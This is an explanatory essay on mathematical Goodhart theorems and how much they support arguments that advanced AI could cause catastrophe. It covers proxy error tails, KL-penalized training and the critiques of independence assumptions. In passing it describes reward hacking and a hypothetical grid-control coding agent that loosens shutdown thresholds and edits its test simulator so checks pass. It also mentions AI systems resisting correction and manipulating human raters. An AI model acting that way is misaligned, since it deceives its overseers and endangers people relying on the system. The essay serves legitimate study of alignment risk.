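# How much idealized Goodhart theorems support the case for AI catastrophe

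## What is a Goodhart theorem, and where does it enter the case for AI catastrophe?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure of something becomes less reliable once people start basing decisions on it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). The popular wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

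IBM once paid its programmers per line of code. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Goodhart's Curse* that such a scheme makes the number of lines even less related to real productivity than it was before. Something similar happens in AI training, where a learning algorithm adjusts a system to raise a number called the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a system that learned to play a racing video game from a badly chosen reward and got a high score without completing the course.

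A Goodhart theorem is a mathematical version of Goodhart's law. Given a true goal, an imperfect measure of that goal and a model of optimization, it describes what happens to the goal as optimization gets stronger. Several researchers use such theorems in arguing that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. How much the theorems support that argument depends on their assumptions.

### True utility, proxy and error

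Write V for true utility, meaning what the designer actually wants, as a number for each possible outcome. Write U for the proxy, the measure that the system optimizes in its place. The error X is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

If a grader gives 9 points to an essay that deserves 6, then V = 6, U = 9 and X = 3. The equation holds for any U and V because X is just the difference between them, so a theorem's substantive assumptions are the ones it makes about X.

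The most common extra assumption is independence, which means that among the outcomes the optimizer selects from, the error X has the same distribution whatever the true value V is. Suppose the grader tosses a coin for each essay and adds or subtracts 2 points. An essay worth 3 gets 1 or 5 and an essay worth 8 gets 6 or 10, so the error is independent of the essay's worth. Now suppose the grader gives 4 extra points for padding, and only weak essays contain padding. The essay worth 3 gets 7 and the essay worth 8 gets 8. Independence fails here because anyone who knows an essay's true worth can predict its error.

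The other property that matters is how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. In symbols, X is heavy-tailed when e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every t > 0. The number of heads before the first tail in a series of coin tosses is light-tailed. The chance that it reaches 10 is 1 in 1,024, and every further 10 heads divides the chance by another 1,024. If X instead reaches k or more with probability 1/(k + 1)², it is heavy-tailed. Going from 10 to 20 divides the chance by less than 4, and the factor keeps shrinking further out, to about 1.2 for going from 100 to 110.

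### Conditioning, and three outcomes that are easy to confuse

The simplest model of optimization is conditioning, which means keeping only the outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. Kwa and colleagues note that this could describe an agent that picks at random among all the actions it finds acceptable. The model leaves out how training works, but it makes the math easy.

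Suppose the true utility V is the roll of a fair die. The baseline, the average V of an unselected outcome, is then 3.5. The table gives the average V of the selected outcomes when each of three errors is added to V: the coin-tossing error from above, the heavy-tailed one, and a dependent error that follows the heavy-tailed distribution when the die shows 1 and is zero otherwise.

| Keep outcomes with U of at least | Light-tailed, independent error | Heavy-tailed, independent error | Heavy-tailed error on the worst outcomes only |
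|---|---|---|---|
| (no selection) | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 5.10 | 5.36 | 5.86 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 4.30 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 5.10 | 3.56 | 1.00 |

With the light-tailed error, selection raises V from 3.5 to 5.1, and V stays there as the threshold goes from 6 to 100. Other light-tailed errors let V keep rising to whatever maximum it has. With the heavy-tailed error, V rises and then falls back towards the baseline, because almost every outcome that clears a threshold of 100 does so through an extreme error, and extreme errors are as common among low rolls as among high ones. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, a technical term for true utility ending no higher than the baseline while the proxy rises without limit.

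V falls below the baseline only in the last column, where whoever set the target would have done better not to select at all. That column also looks the best of the three at a threshold of 6, which is some reason not to read much into early success.

Informal discussions conflate these outcomes, and the published terms don't always distinguish them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper studies the correlation between goal and measure as optimization proceeds, so "harmful" means that further optimization makes things worse. In the heavy-tailed column, raising the threshold from 6 to 100 is harmful in this sense, even though V never falls below its value with no selection.

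*The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes a fourth claim, that maximizing U raises V by less than maximizing V would. This is true of every imperfect proxy, almost by definition, and is too weak to worry anyone. That maximizing U actually lowers V is a further claim, which can be false.

### The base policy and KL divergence

Developers of language models usually train a model rather than pick outcomes from a list. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, they start with a model that has already learned to produce text, fit a reward function to human judgements, and train the model to score well on it. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, and the base policy is the model's behaviour before this last stage. The reward function is only trustworthy on outputs like those the humans judged, so developers often add a penalty for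 moving away from the base policy.

They measure the straying by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each output x, take the logarithm of its new probability P(x) divided by its old probability Q(x), and average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

A policy that is unchanged from the start of training has a divergence of zero. The training objective is to maximize average U minus β times the divergence, where β sets how heavily divergence is penalized.

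A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the benefit of the penalty. The base policy gives a good answer 49% of the time (true utility 0.9, proxy score 0.62), a mediocre answer 49% of the time (true utility 0.6, proxy score 0.48), and a "hack" 2% of the time (true utility 0.4, proxy score 0.64). The hack therefore gets the highest proxy score by a narrow margin, despite having the lowest true utility. Proxy score and true utility still correlate positively across the base policy's outputs, so anyone who checked the proxy on ordinary samples would have found it informative.

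The baseline here is 0.74. Switching entirely to the good answer produces a divergence of 0.71 (in natural logarithms), while switching entirely to the hack produces 3.9, because the hack was so unlikely to begin with. The best policy has an average V of about 0.86 when the penalty weight β is 0.05, 0.55 when it is 0.005, and 0.40 when it is 0.001. As the penalty weakens, true utility first rises and then falls, which AI researchers call overoptimization. In this example it ends well below the baseline. The error again depends on V, because the proxy overrates the worst output and underrates the other two.

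### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that using a proxy can fail, and selecting on a noisy measure is only one of them. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of their paper, illustrates each with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

- Regressional: selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Height does help, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is a good deal shorter.
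- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy, the world may differ from the one in which people observed the correlation. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and would have struggled to play at all.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that doesn't touch the goal, or the other way round. Taking up basketball will not make anyone taller.
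- Adversarial: other agents respond to the choice of proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The theorems with independent errors model only the regressional mechanism. They assume that the distribution of the error X stays the same whatever the true value V is and however hard anyone optimizes. Wadlow's case violates that assumption because the disorder that made him extreme on the proxy also made him bad at basketball. The IBM programmers' case violates it too, because they changed their behaviour in response to the measure. The standard everyday example of Goodhart's law is therefore adversarial.

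Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure the most fundamental of the four kinds because any inexact measure diverges from the goal in the tail, which makes the failure unavoidable. They also point out that when the noise is normally distributed, strong selection still leaves V higher than it would otherwise have been, so a failure can be unavoidable without being damaging.

### The argument for catastrophe, step by step

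Writers who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe rarely rest their case on Goodhart's law alone. The argument that uses it has four steps.

1. The objectives that designers give to AI systems are imperfect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes training rewards that developers assemble from human annotations, labels by other AI systems, or automatic checks, none of which is the thing developers want. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, add that finite data and imperfect training leave a second gap, between the objective as written and what the model ends up doing.
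2. Strong optimization separates the proxy from the goal. An optimizer that cares only about U will tend to land where U overstates V, with no ill will required, and a more powerful one searches more options and so finds more of the errors.
3. The separation is harmful. True utility ends up below where it would have stood had nobody built the system.
4. The harm is vast, and nobody can correct it afterwards.

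Goodhart theorems address step 2. *Goodhart's Curse* makes the informal case for that step with a small example. An agent chooses among ten actions by estimated utility. Five are worth 10 each, with estimates that typically err by about 2; the other five are worth −20 each, with estimates that typically err by about 100. Every estimate is right on average, but one of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about 90% of the time, because estimates with larger errors are more likely to be far too high. In this example the worse actions have the larger errors, so the error isn't independent of an action's true value. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for the effect "in a convincing way", and the theorems are attempts to do so.

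Steps 3 and 4 draw on other ideas, two of which AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out before disputing the case as a whole. The first is that human value is fragile, so an agent with values merely similar to ours would create a future worth almost nothing. The second is that most goals give a capable agent reason to seek control over everything. Maier and colleagues use the second idea to reach step 4, arguing that systems under strong optimization would come to resist correction because it gets in the way of a high score.

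The steps are easy to confuse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Goodhart's law as a correlation that breaks down at some level of optimization, after which performance on the real objective worsens. The breakdown is step 2. The worsening needs its own argument and is only part of the way to step 3. In the middle column of the table, for example, V worsens but never drops below the baseline.

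Experience so far also leaves a gap between the steps. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most known examples of systems exploiting a flawed reward are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective once they see the problem. Their harmful example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. It scores very well on the proxy until the day of the blackout. The example is alarming mostly because of the grid and what the agent has permission to change on it, and neither follows from any assumption about the distribution of X.

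*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two versions of the claim in step 2. The weaker version is that for every flawed goal there is some dangerous amount of optimization, and the stronger is that a single amount is dangerous for every flawed goal. Under the weaker version, the dangerous amount might be far more than any system people build will ever apply. A theorem about the limit of infinite optimization is at most evidence for the weaker version, unless it also gives a rate of convergence.

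Critics of the independent-error theorems argue that the theorems are nearly irrelevant to trained AI systems, because proxies in these systems fail in particular kinds of situations, so their errors depend on true utility. Defenders argue that assuming independence isolates a real mechanism, in which optimization increases the error rather than true utility even when nothing links the error to bad outcomes.

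## What do the theorems with independent errors prove?

Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems and a corollary about what happens to true utility V under optimization for the proxy U = V + X. Only Theorems 4, 5 and 6 require the error X to be independent of V, so an objection to independence doesn't affect the others. Theorems 5 and 6 are the easiest to start with because they use conditioning.

### Conditioning on a high score

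Suppose selection keeps only outcomes with a proxy score of at least t. An outcome with true utility v needs an error of at least t − v to be kept, so an outcome that is one unit better needs one unit less error. How much does that raise its chance of being kept?

If X has a standard normal distribution, an error of at least 10 is about 40,000 times as likely as an error of at least 11, and the better outcome's advantage grows with the threshold. If X has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the ratio is 2.7 at every threshold. If X exceeds x with probability x⁻³, the ratio is only 1.33, and it falls to 1.003 for errors of around 1,000, so a very high threshold barely favours good outcomes over bad ones.

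Theorem 5 covers the last kind of error. It assumes that X and V are independent, and also that:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent draws of X, then Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

The conclusion is that expected true utility, E[V | X + V ≥ t], approaches its baseline, E[V], as t grows.

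Being subexponential is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier write-up of the proof, notes that log-normal distributions and power laws are both subexponential, and that well-behaved heavy-tailed distributions that aren't take some effort to construct. The definition uses 2 because the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a large x is about twice the chance that a single draw does. So if the ratio approaches 2, a huge sum almost always contains one term that was huge by itself.

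In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman illustrates this with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, many of them are probably a bit over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million. Wierman calls the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle, which is another technical use of "catastrophe".

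The reason is that a large total is most likely to come from one very large error when the tails are heavy, and from two moderately large errors when they are light. If two independent heavy-tailed errors each exceed x with probability x⁻³, the probability that at least one exceeds 100 is about 2 in a million. The probability that both exceed 50, which also gives a total of at least 100, is 64 in a trillion, or about 30,000 times smaller. For two independent standard normal errors, which have light tails, and a total of at least 6, it is about 900 times more likely that both exceed 3 than that either exceeds 6.

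In Theorem 5 the two terms are X and V, and the third condition ensures that when their sum clears a high threshold t, the reason is almost always a large X. The proof splits the possible values of V into four ranges. For ordinary values of V, the tail of X is so flat near t that they all have nearly the same chance of clearing the threshold, so selection leaves their distribution almost unchanged. Very negative values of V were already rare, and selection makes them rarer. Moderately large values of V clear the threshold only if X is moderately large too, and that combination is much less likely than a large X alone. Values of V near t are much rarer than values of X near t. In the limit, only the ordinary values affect the average of V after selection, so it approaches the average before selection.

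The error's tail must be heavier than true utility's by a wide enough margin. If V exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵃ and X exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵇ, the third condition requires a to be greater than b + 1. With a = 3.5 and b = 3, the error has the heavier tail but the condition fails. At a threshold of one million, about 999 in 1,000 selected outcomes pass because of large errors and have ordinary true utility. The remaining one has a true utility of a million or more, which lifts the average above 1,000. As the threshold rises, average true utility keeps growing, although the typical selected outcome gets no better.

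### Very light-tailed error

Theorem 6 is the optimistic counterpart. It assumes that X and V are independent, that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows, and that V has a finite mean and no upper bound. V's upper tail can otherwise have any shape. Under these assumptions, E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit as t grows.

The proof picks any level c and compares the selected outcomes that have V below c with those that have V above c + 1. The ratio of the first group to the second is at most

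[Pr(X > t − c) / Pr(X > t − c − 1)] · [Pr(V < c) / Pr(V > c + 1)].

The second bracket doesn't depend on t, and the first approaches 0, so outcomes below c eventually disappear from the selection, however high c is.

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and that V has variance 1 and X has variance 4. Then V accounts for one fifth of the variance of U = V + X, and E[V | U = u] = u/5. A score of 10 gives an expected V of 2, with error making up the other 8. U is a terrible proxy in the sense that it overstates the expected V of high scorers fivefold. But a score of 100 gives an expected V of 20, and expected V keeps rising with the score without limit.

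If X is instead a heavy-tailed error with the same variance (a scaled Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom), the expected V is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and about 0.04 at a score of 100. The correlation between proxy and true utility is 0.45 with either error, so nobody could tell from the correlation which error they had.

Neither theorem covers exponential errors. Their tails are too light for Theorem 5, and the ratio in Theorem 6 stays constant instead of approaching 0. If V ~ N(0, 1) and X is exponential with mean 1, the expected V of the selected outcomes levels off at 1 as selection gets stronger.

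When the error is independent, an optimizer that conditions on the proxy can waste all of its effort, as in Theorem 5, but it can't push expected true utility below the baseline. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short argument for this. When the error is x, the outcomes that clear the threshold t are those with V ≥ t − x, and keeping only the upper part of a distribution can't lower its average. Under independence V has the same distribution for every x, so averaging over x gives E[V | X + V ≥ t] ≥ E[V].

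The theorems concern limits, so they don't establish how much optimization it takes before true utility declines. Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N selection, which draws N outcomes and keeps the one with the highest proxy value U. They drew true utility V and error X independently, gave V twice the standard deviation of X (except for one error distribution with infinite variance), and let N go from 1 to 65,536. With normal error, V rose throughout. With log-normal or Student t error, V peaked at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined in five of the six combinations they tried; in the sixth it peaked much later. With the infinite-variance error, V never rose noticeably above the baseline. So the decline in Theorem 5 doesn't always need astronomical amounts of optimization, even when most of the variation in the proxy comes from true utility.

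### KL-penalized training without independence

Theorems 1 to 3 and Corollary 1 concern KL-penalized training, which is closer to how developers train language models. They don't assume independence.

Theorem 1 proves that a very small change to a heavy-tailed distribution, measured by KL divergence, can raise its mean by any amount. For any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, and any M and ε greater than 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) < ε.

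Suppose the base policy earns a reward above t with probability t⁻³, for every t of at least 1. Its mean reward is 1.5. Pick a large t and build a new policy by raising the probability of a reward above t from t⁻³ to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities of outputs on either side of t. Rewards above t average 1.5t, so the mean rises by about (10/t) · 1.5t = 15, whatever t was. The cost is

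(10/t) · ln[(10/t) / t⁻³] + (1 − 10/t) · ln[(1 − 10/t) / (1 − t⁻³)].

This comes to about 0.15 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. In the second case, the new policy makes the extreme outputs ten trillion times as likely as before, but the divergence stays small because it uses only the logarithm of that factor, weighted by the 1 in 100,000 chance that the new policy produces such an output.

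The same manoeuvre gets a worse deal with other tails.

| Base policy's reward | Rise in mean reward | Cost at t = 1,000 | Cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, t⁻³ | about 15 | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Exponential, e⁻ᵗ | about 10 | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Standard normal | about 10 | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

Theorem 2 generalizes the contrast. If Q is light-tailed, a bound on KL(P‖Q) also bounds the mean of P, and any gain in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. For a standard normal Q, the gain is at most the square root of twice the divergence, which is 0.55 for 0.15 nats and about 0.02 for 0.0003 nats.

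Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions of numbers to policies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far and the added token fully determine the next state, and in the standard setup the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore reweight all finished texts by a factor that depends only on their reward, then work backwards to the token-by-token probabilities that would produce the reweighted distribution. The resulting policy has a mean reward above M and a divergence below ε.

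Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3. It assumes that true utility V is light-tailed under the base policy but that errors make the proxy U heavy-tailed. Theorem 3 then shows that there are policies whose average U goes to infinity while their divergence from the base policy goes to zero. Theorem 2 shows that the average V of those policies is, in the limit, no higher than the baseline. In the example with t = 1,000,000, the proxy gains 15, while a normally distributed V can gain at most about 0.02 standard deviations.

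Independence between errors and true utility plays no part because Theorem 3 involves only the distribution of U, and Theorem 2 only the distribution of V. V can't rise because the policy as a whole has hardly changed.

The assumption that V is light-tailed matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post that explains these results, says that if V is heavy-tailed, nothing follows about its average, which could even go to minus infinity. A policy that behaves normally 99,999 times in 100,000 can still have a terrible average V if the remaining output is bad enough.

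### Would training find such a policy?

Corollary 1 is an existence result. When the proxy is heavy-tailed, the training objective (average U minus β times the divergence) has no maximum, and the policies in the corollary are one of many families that score extremely well. Kwa and colleagues think that in practice reward and divergence would more likely both go to infinity, which might allow V to grow too.

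They do describe arrangements that would make the bad outcome more likely. One applies a function with an upper limit to the average reward before subtracting the penalty. Once the reward term is close to its limit, the objective can improve only if the divergence shrinks, so every near-optimal policy has about the baseline level of V.

Some developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. Theorem 2 then gives an upper bound on V, and Kwa and colleagues expect V to end up near the baseline. Their argument uses a toy model in which the policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits increase the divergence, so to stay at the target the policy has to make exploits rarer or lower the quality of its ordinary responses. When the proxy score is already large, lowering quality reduces it much less than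 making exploits rarer does. The argument is only as strong as the toy model, since no theorem shows that training would sacrifice quality in this way.

A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds another remedy, capping the factor by which any action's probability can increase. The worked example multiplies some probabilities by ten million or more, which a cap would prevent.

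The same post says that such a policy would be difficult to distinguish from the base policy just by watching it act. It originally said "impossible", but a commenter objected that the enormous rewards would probably have to come up first during training, when they would be conspicuous, and the reply conceded the point. The post also distinguishes these rare failures from a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it has a good chance of seizing power. The theorems don't require a system that plans or understands its situation.

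### Theorem 4: why independent light-tailed error drops out

Theorem 4 is about the optimal policy for the penalized objective, not just the existence of some policy. If X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's average V goes to infinity as the penalty weight β goes to zero. The formal statement doesn't include independence as a condition, but Kwa and colleagues list it as a requirement in their discussion.

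Their proof starts from the fact that the optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(U/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rest of the argument here is the author's own derivation, not theirs. Since U = V + X, the multiplier factorizes:

exp(U/β) = exp(X/β) · exp(V/β).

Write f_V and f_X for the densities of V and X under the base policy. Under independence their joint density is f_V(v) · f_X(x), so after training it is proportional to

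[f_V(v) · exp(v/β)] · [f_X(x) · exp(x/β)].

Summing over all values of x gives the distribution of V alone. The second bracket becomes a constant, which rescaling removes, leaving f_V(v) · exp(v/β) divided by its total. The error doesn't appear in this expression, so V has exactly the distribution it would have had if the developer had trained on true utility with the same β. As β shrinks, the distribution shifts toward higher values of V.

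Independent light-tailed error never reverses the improvement in V, but it makes the improvement smaller for a given divergence. Take V ~ N(0, 1) and X ~ N(0, 4) again, with β = 0.5. The optimal policy has an average V of 2 and an average X of 8, the same as conditioning on a score of 10. Its divergence is 10 nats, 2 from the shift in V and 8 from the shift in X. Training on V alone could have raised the average V to about 4.5 with the same divergence.

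The derivation requires the averages of exp(sX) and exp(sV) to be finite for every s > 0, because s = 1/β grows without limit. Light-tailedness guarantees this only for some s > 0. For example, an exponential error with mean 1 is light-tailed, but the average of exp(X/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less, and then no optimal policy exists. Normal and bounded variables satisfy the condition for every s.

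### Correlation among the selected

El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead keep the top fraction α of outcomes by proxy score and calculate the correlation between U and V among those that remain. With independent errors, the correlation before selection is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of V, so ρ = 0.9 corresponds to an ε of about 0.48. They study five cases with independent errors.

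In the first, V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Once the threshold passes 1, the correlation is exactly zero and the average V stays constant, which is their weak Goodhart's law. If the error has a mean of 0.1, the average stays at about 0.9, well above the baseline of 0.5.

In the second case, both V and X are normal. Among the selected outcomes, the correlation between the proxy and V goes to zero extremely slowly, and it stays substantial until the selected fraction α falls to roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For a proxy with an initial correlation of 0.99, that is about 1 outcome in 50 billion. Even then, stricter selection still raises the average V, which grows in proportion to the threshold. The correlation shrinks because the remaining scores are so close together that noise accounts for most of the differences between them.

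In the third case, V is uniform and the error follows a power law, which makes the correlation negative. Suppose the density of the error falls off as x⁻⁴, so that errors above x average 1.5x. With a threshold of 10, an outcome with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, so its average score when selected is 1 + 13.5 = 14.5. An outcome with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10 and averages 15. Worse outcomes need bigger errors to reach the threshold and then overshoot it by more on average, so the highest scores among the selected tend to belong to the worst outcomes. As α goes to zero, the average V returns to the baseline, in line with Theorem 5.

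They draw a rule of thumb from this case that selection should be no narrower than the top α = √(ρ⁻² − 1), which equals ε. They put the limit at the top 49% for a proxy with correlation ρ = 0.9 (the formula gives 48.4%) and at the top 14% for ρ = 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule behind these numbers is a heuristic for small errors and a bounded goal, not a theorem. An error almost half as large as the signal isn't small. In Kwa and colleagues' simulation, where the finite-variance proxies had a correlation of about 0.89, following the rule would have meant stopping at the better of two draws, but V usually kept rising until at least the best of 100 draws. With normal errors, there is no reason to stop at any point.

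In the fourth case, both V and X have power-law tails. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1 and the proxy is excellent. If the error has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative, though only under much stronger selection than the rule of thumb suggests. In their example ε is 1/256, but the effect only appears when selection keeps about 1 outcome in 4 million. Their formula gives a negative correlation only when the two exponents differ by more than 1. With exponents of 4 for V and 3.5 for the error, the constant they describe as positive is negative, so the correlation is positive. The third condition of Theorem 5 has the same boundary.

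They couldn't solve the fifth case, a uniform V with log-normal error. Their numerical calculations suggest that V rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, but they warn that the calculations may be unreliable. Theorem 5 implies that V must eventually return to the baseline, because log-normal errors are subexponential and a uniform V is bounded. The second rise is therefore either temporary or a numerical artefact.

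In the table, the numbered results come from Kwa and colleagues and the others from El-Mhamdi and Hoang.

| Theorem or case | Assumptions | Model of optimization | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Heavy-tailed distribution with finite mean; no independence | Any shift with small KL divergence | Some shift gives an arbitrarily high mean at arbitrarily small divergence |
| Theorem 2 | Light-tailed distribution; no independence | Any shift with bounded KL divergence | Mean stays bounded; gain vanishes as divergence goes to zero |
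| Theorem 3 | Heavy-tailed proxy with finite mean; reward depends only on the finished text; no independence | Policy with small KL divergence | Some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy score at arbitrarily small divergence |
| Corollary 1 | Heavy-tailed U, light-tailed V; no independence | Policies with KL divergence going to zero | U can go to infinity while V ends no higher than the baseline |
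| Theorem 4 | Independent, light-tailed X and V (with finite exponential moments of every order); V unbounded; U continuous | Optimal KL-penalized policy as β goes to zero | V goes to infinity |
| Theorem 5 | Independent X and V; X subexponential; V has a finite mean and a tail lighter by more than a linear factor | Conditioning | V returns to the baseline |
| Theorem 6 | Independent X and V; Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero; V unbounded with finite mean | Conditioning | V goes to infinity |
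| Uniform V, exponential X | Independence | Keeping the top fraction α | V reaches a plateau |
| Normal V, normal X | Independence | Keeping the top fraction α | Correlation fades slowly; V keeps rising |
| Uniform V, power-law X | Independence; finite error variance | Keeping the top fraction α | Correlation turns negative; V returns to the baseline |
| Power-law V, power-law X | Independence; finite variances | Keeping the top fraction α | Correlation approaches 1 if V has the heavier tail; turns negative if X's tail is heavier by more than a linear factor |
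| Uniform V, log-normal X | Independence | Keeping the top fraction α | Numerical results only: V rises, falls and rises again; by Theorem 5 it ends at the baseline |

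## Do the assumptions make these theorems irrelevant?

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Drake Thomas, 2023) applied the conditioning theorems to a plan for getting safety research from an untrusted AI system. The system produces a huge number of proposals, and people keep only the ones they rate highest. V is a proposal's true quality, U is its rating and X is the raters' error. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, Theorem 5 implies that very strict selection yields proposals no better on average than ones picked at random.

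Thomas, who later co-wrote the paper with Kwa, concedes that two of the model's assumptions fail in real life: that X and V are independent, and that optimization works like conditioning. On independence, more complicated proposals probably have larger effects on the world, so their true quality varies more. They are also harder to evaluate, so the errors vary more. Sometimes the dependence would help, since a formal proof can be both excellent and easy to check. Readers took both objections much further in the comments, and Thomas and a co-author defended the model.

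### Proxies that fail in unfamiliar situations

One reader argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiles are a good sign of happiness in today's world, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Likewise, an expert can probably tell which ordinary research proposals are good, but a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation could get a high rating regardless of its quality. The reader didn't expect such errors to behave like independent noise. Another commenter thought dependent errors were a much more likely cause of catastrophic Goodhart than independent, heavy-tailed ones.

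Adding more judges reduces the effect of independent errors but not of errors that all the judges share. Suppose each judge overrates a proposal by at least 10 points one time in 1,000, and the judges' errors are unrelated. The median of five ratings is too high by at least 10 points only if three or more judges make that mistake, which happens about once in 100 million proposals. But if one proposal in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all people share, all five judges overrate it, and the median is wrong as often as a single rating. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested combining evaluations to remove heavy tails, but added that truly independent evaluations would be very hard to get.

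The reader who raised the smiles example also noted that the post doesn't discuss what the distribution over outcomes represents. This matters because independence depends on both the proxy and the pool of outcomes. Among ordinary proposals, the raters' errors might well be unrelated to quality. But if the pool also includes a few worthless proposals that manipulate the raters, low quality predicts a large error, even though the raters are the same.

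A co-author explained that they had deliberately assumed error and true utility were independent. Earlier papers had already shown how optimizing for one goal can be bad for another, and the co-author found it more interesting that optimization can fail even under independence. In the same reply, they conceded that failures in unfamiliar domains matter more overall, but said they couldn't think of a simple assumption that would capture the dependence.

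This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that noise is harmless so long as nobody is gaming the measure, but it doesn't show that proxies with dependent errors fail at least as badly. In the earlier die example, V returned to the baseline when the heavy-tailed error affected every roll and fell to 1 when it affected only ones. If it affects only sixes, V rises to 6 and stays there. Independence lies between these last two cases, so a failure under independence need not carry over to the more realistic cases.

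### Where would independent errors come from?

Thomas advises anyone who plans to rate an AI system's output to have a reason to believe that the errors are light-tailed, a reason why training will differ importantly from conditioning, or an explanation of why dependence helps them. The forum user rotatingpaguro replied that because additivity and independence are bad assumptions, the advice about tails no longer applies and almost no advice remains.

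rotatingpaguro could think of one situation that might produce additive, independent errors, which is a complex system under small disturbances. Small effects add up roughly linearly, and someone who has studied the system carefully may have accounted for everything except an unrelated remainder. But strong optimization isn't a small disturbance. rotatingpaguro also expected that any weaker condition would face the same question of where it holds in practice.

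The co-author answered by describing how ratings go wrong. Some features of a proposal, such as a solution to a real technical problem, raise its rating and also make it better. Sophisticated vocabulary and an optimistic tone raise the rating for no good reason. At the extreme, a proposal might trick the rater into typing a very large number into the rating box. If vocabulary, tone and tricks have little effect on quality, the rating's error is roughly independent of the proposal's quality.

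That's plausible for text that somebody only reads, but much less plausible for an agent that can act. When Marklund and colleagues' energy-grid agent loosens the thresholds for protective shutdowns, that action both raises the error and lowers V.

rotatingpaguro's own instinct was to use a different model, in which the joint density of V and X is constant along ellipses. The co-author thought such a distribution could arise if every feature affected both V and X to some degree, but found it less natural than independence. The choice makes a large difference. In an elliptical model with means of zero and finite variances, the expected V at a score of u is u · Cov(U, V)/Var(U), however heavy the tails are. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and the two are uncorrelated, that comes to u/5, or 20 at a score of 100. In the earlier example with the same variances, a normal V and an independent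 Student t error, it was about 0.04. (Part of the reason is that V and X have equally heavy tails in the elliptical model.)

The co-author also argued that error and true utility are sometimes approximately independent. This is hard to use because the theorems are about extreme outcomes. When every die roll gets the heavy-tailed error, only about one outcome in a million scores 1,000 or more. Someone who checked 100,000 outcomes and found no relation between error X and true utility V would probably not have seen any of these, though they alone determine the average V at that threshold. Critics have the same difficulty, since finding dependence among ordinary outcomes doesn't establish what the extreme ones are like.

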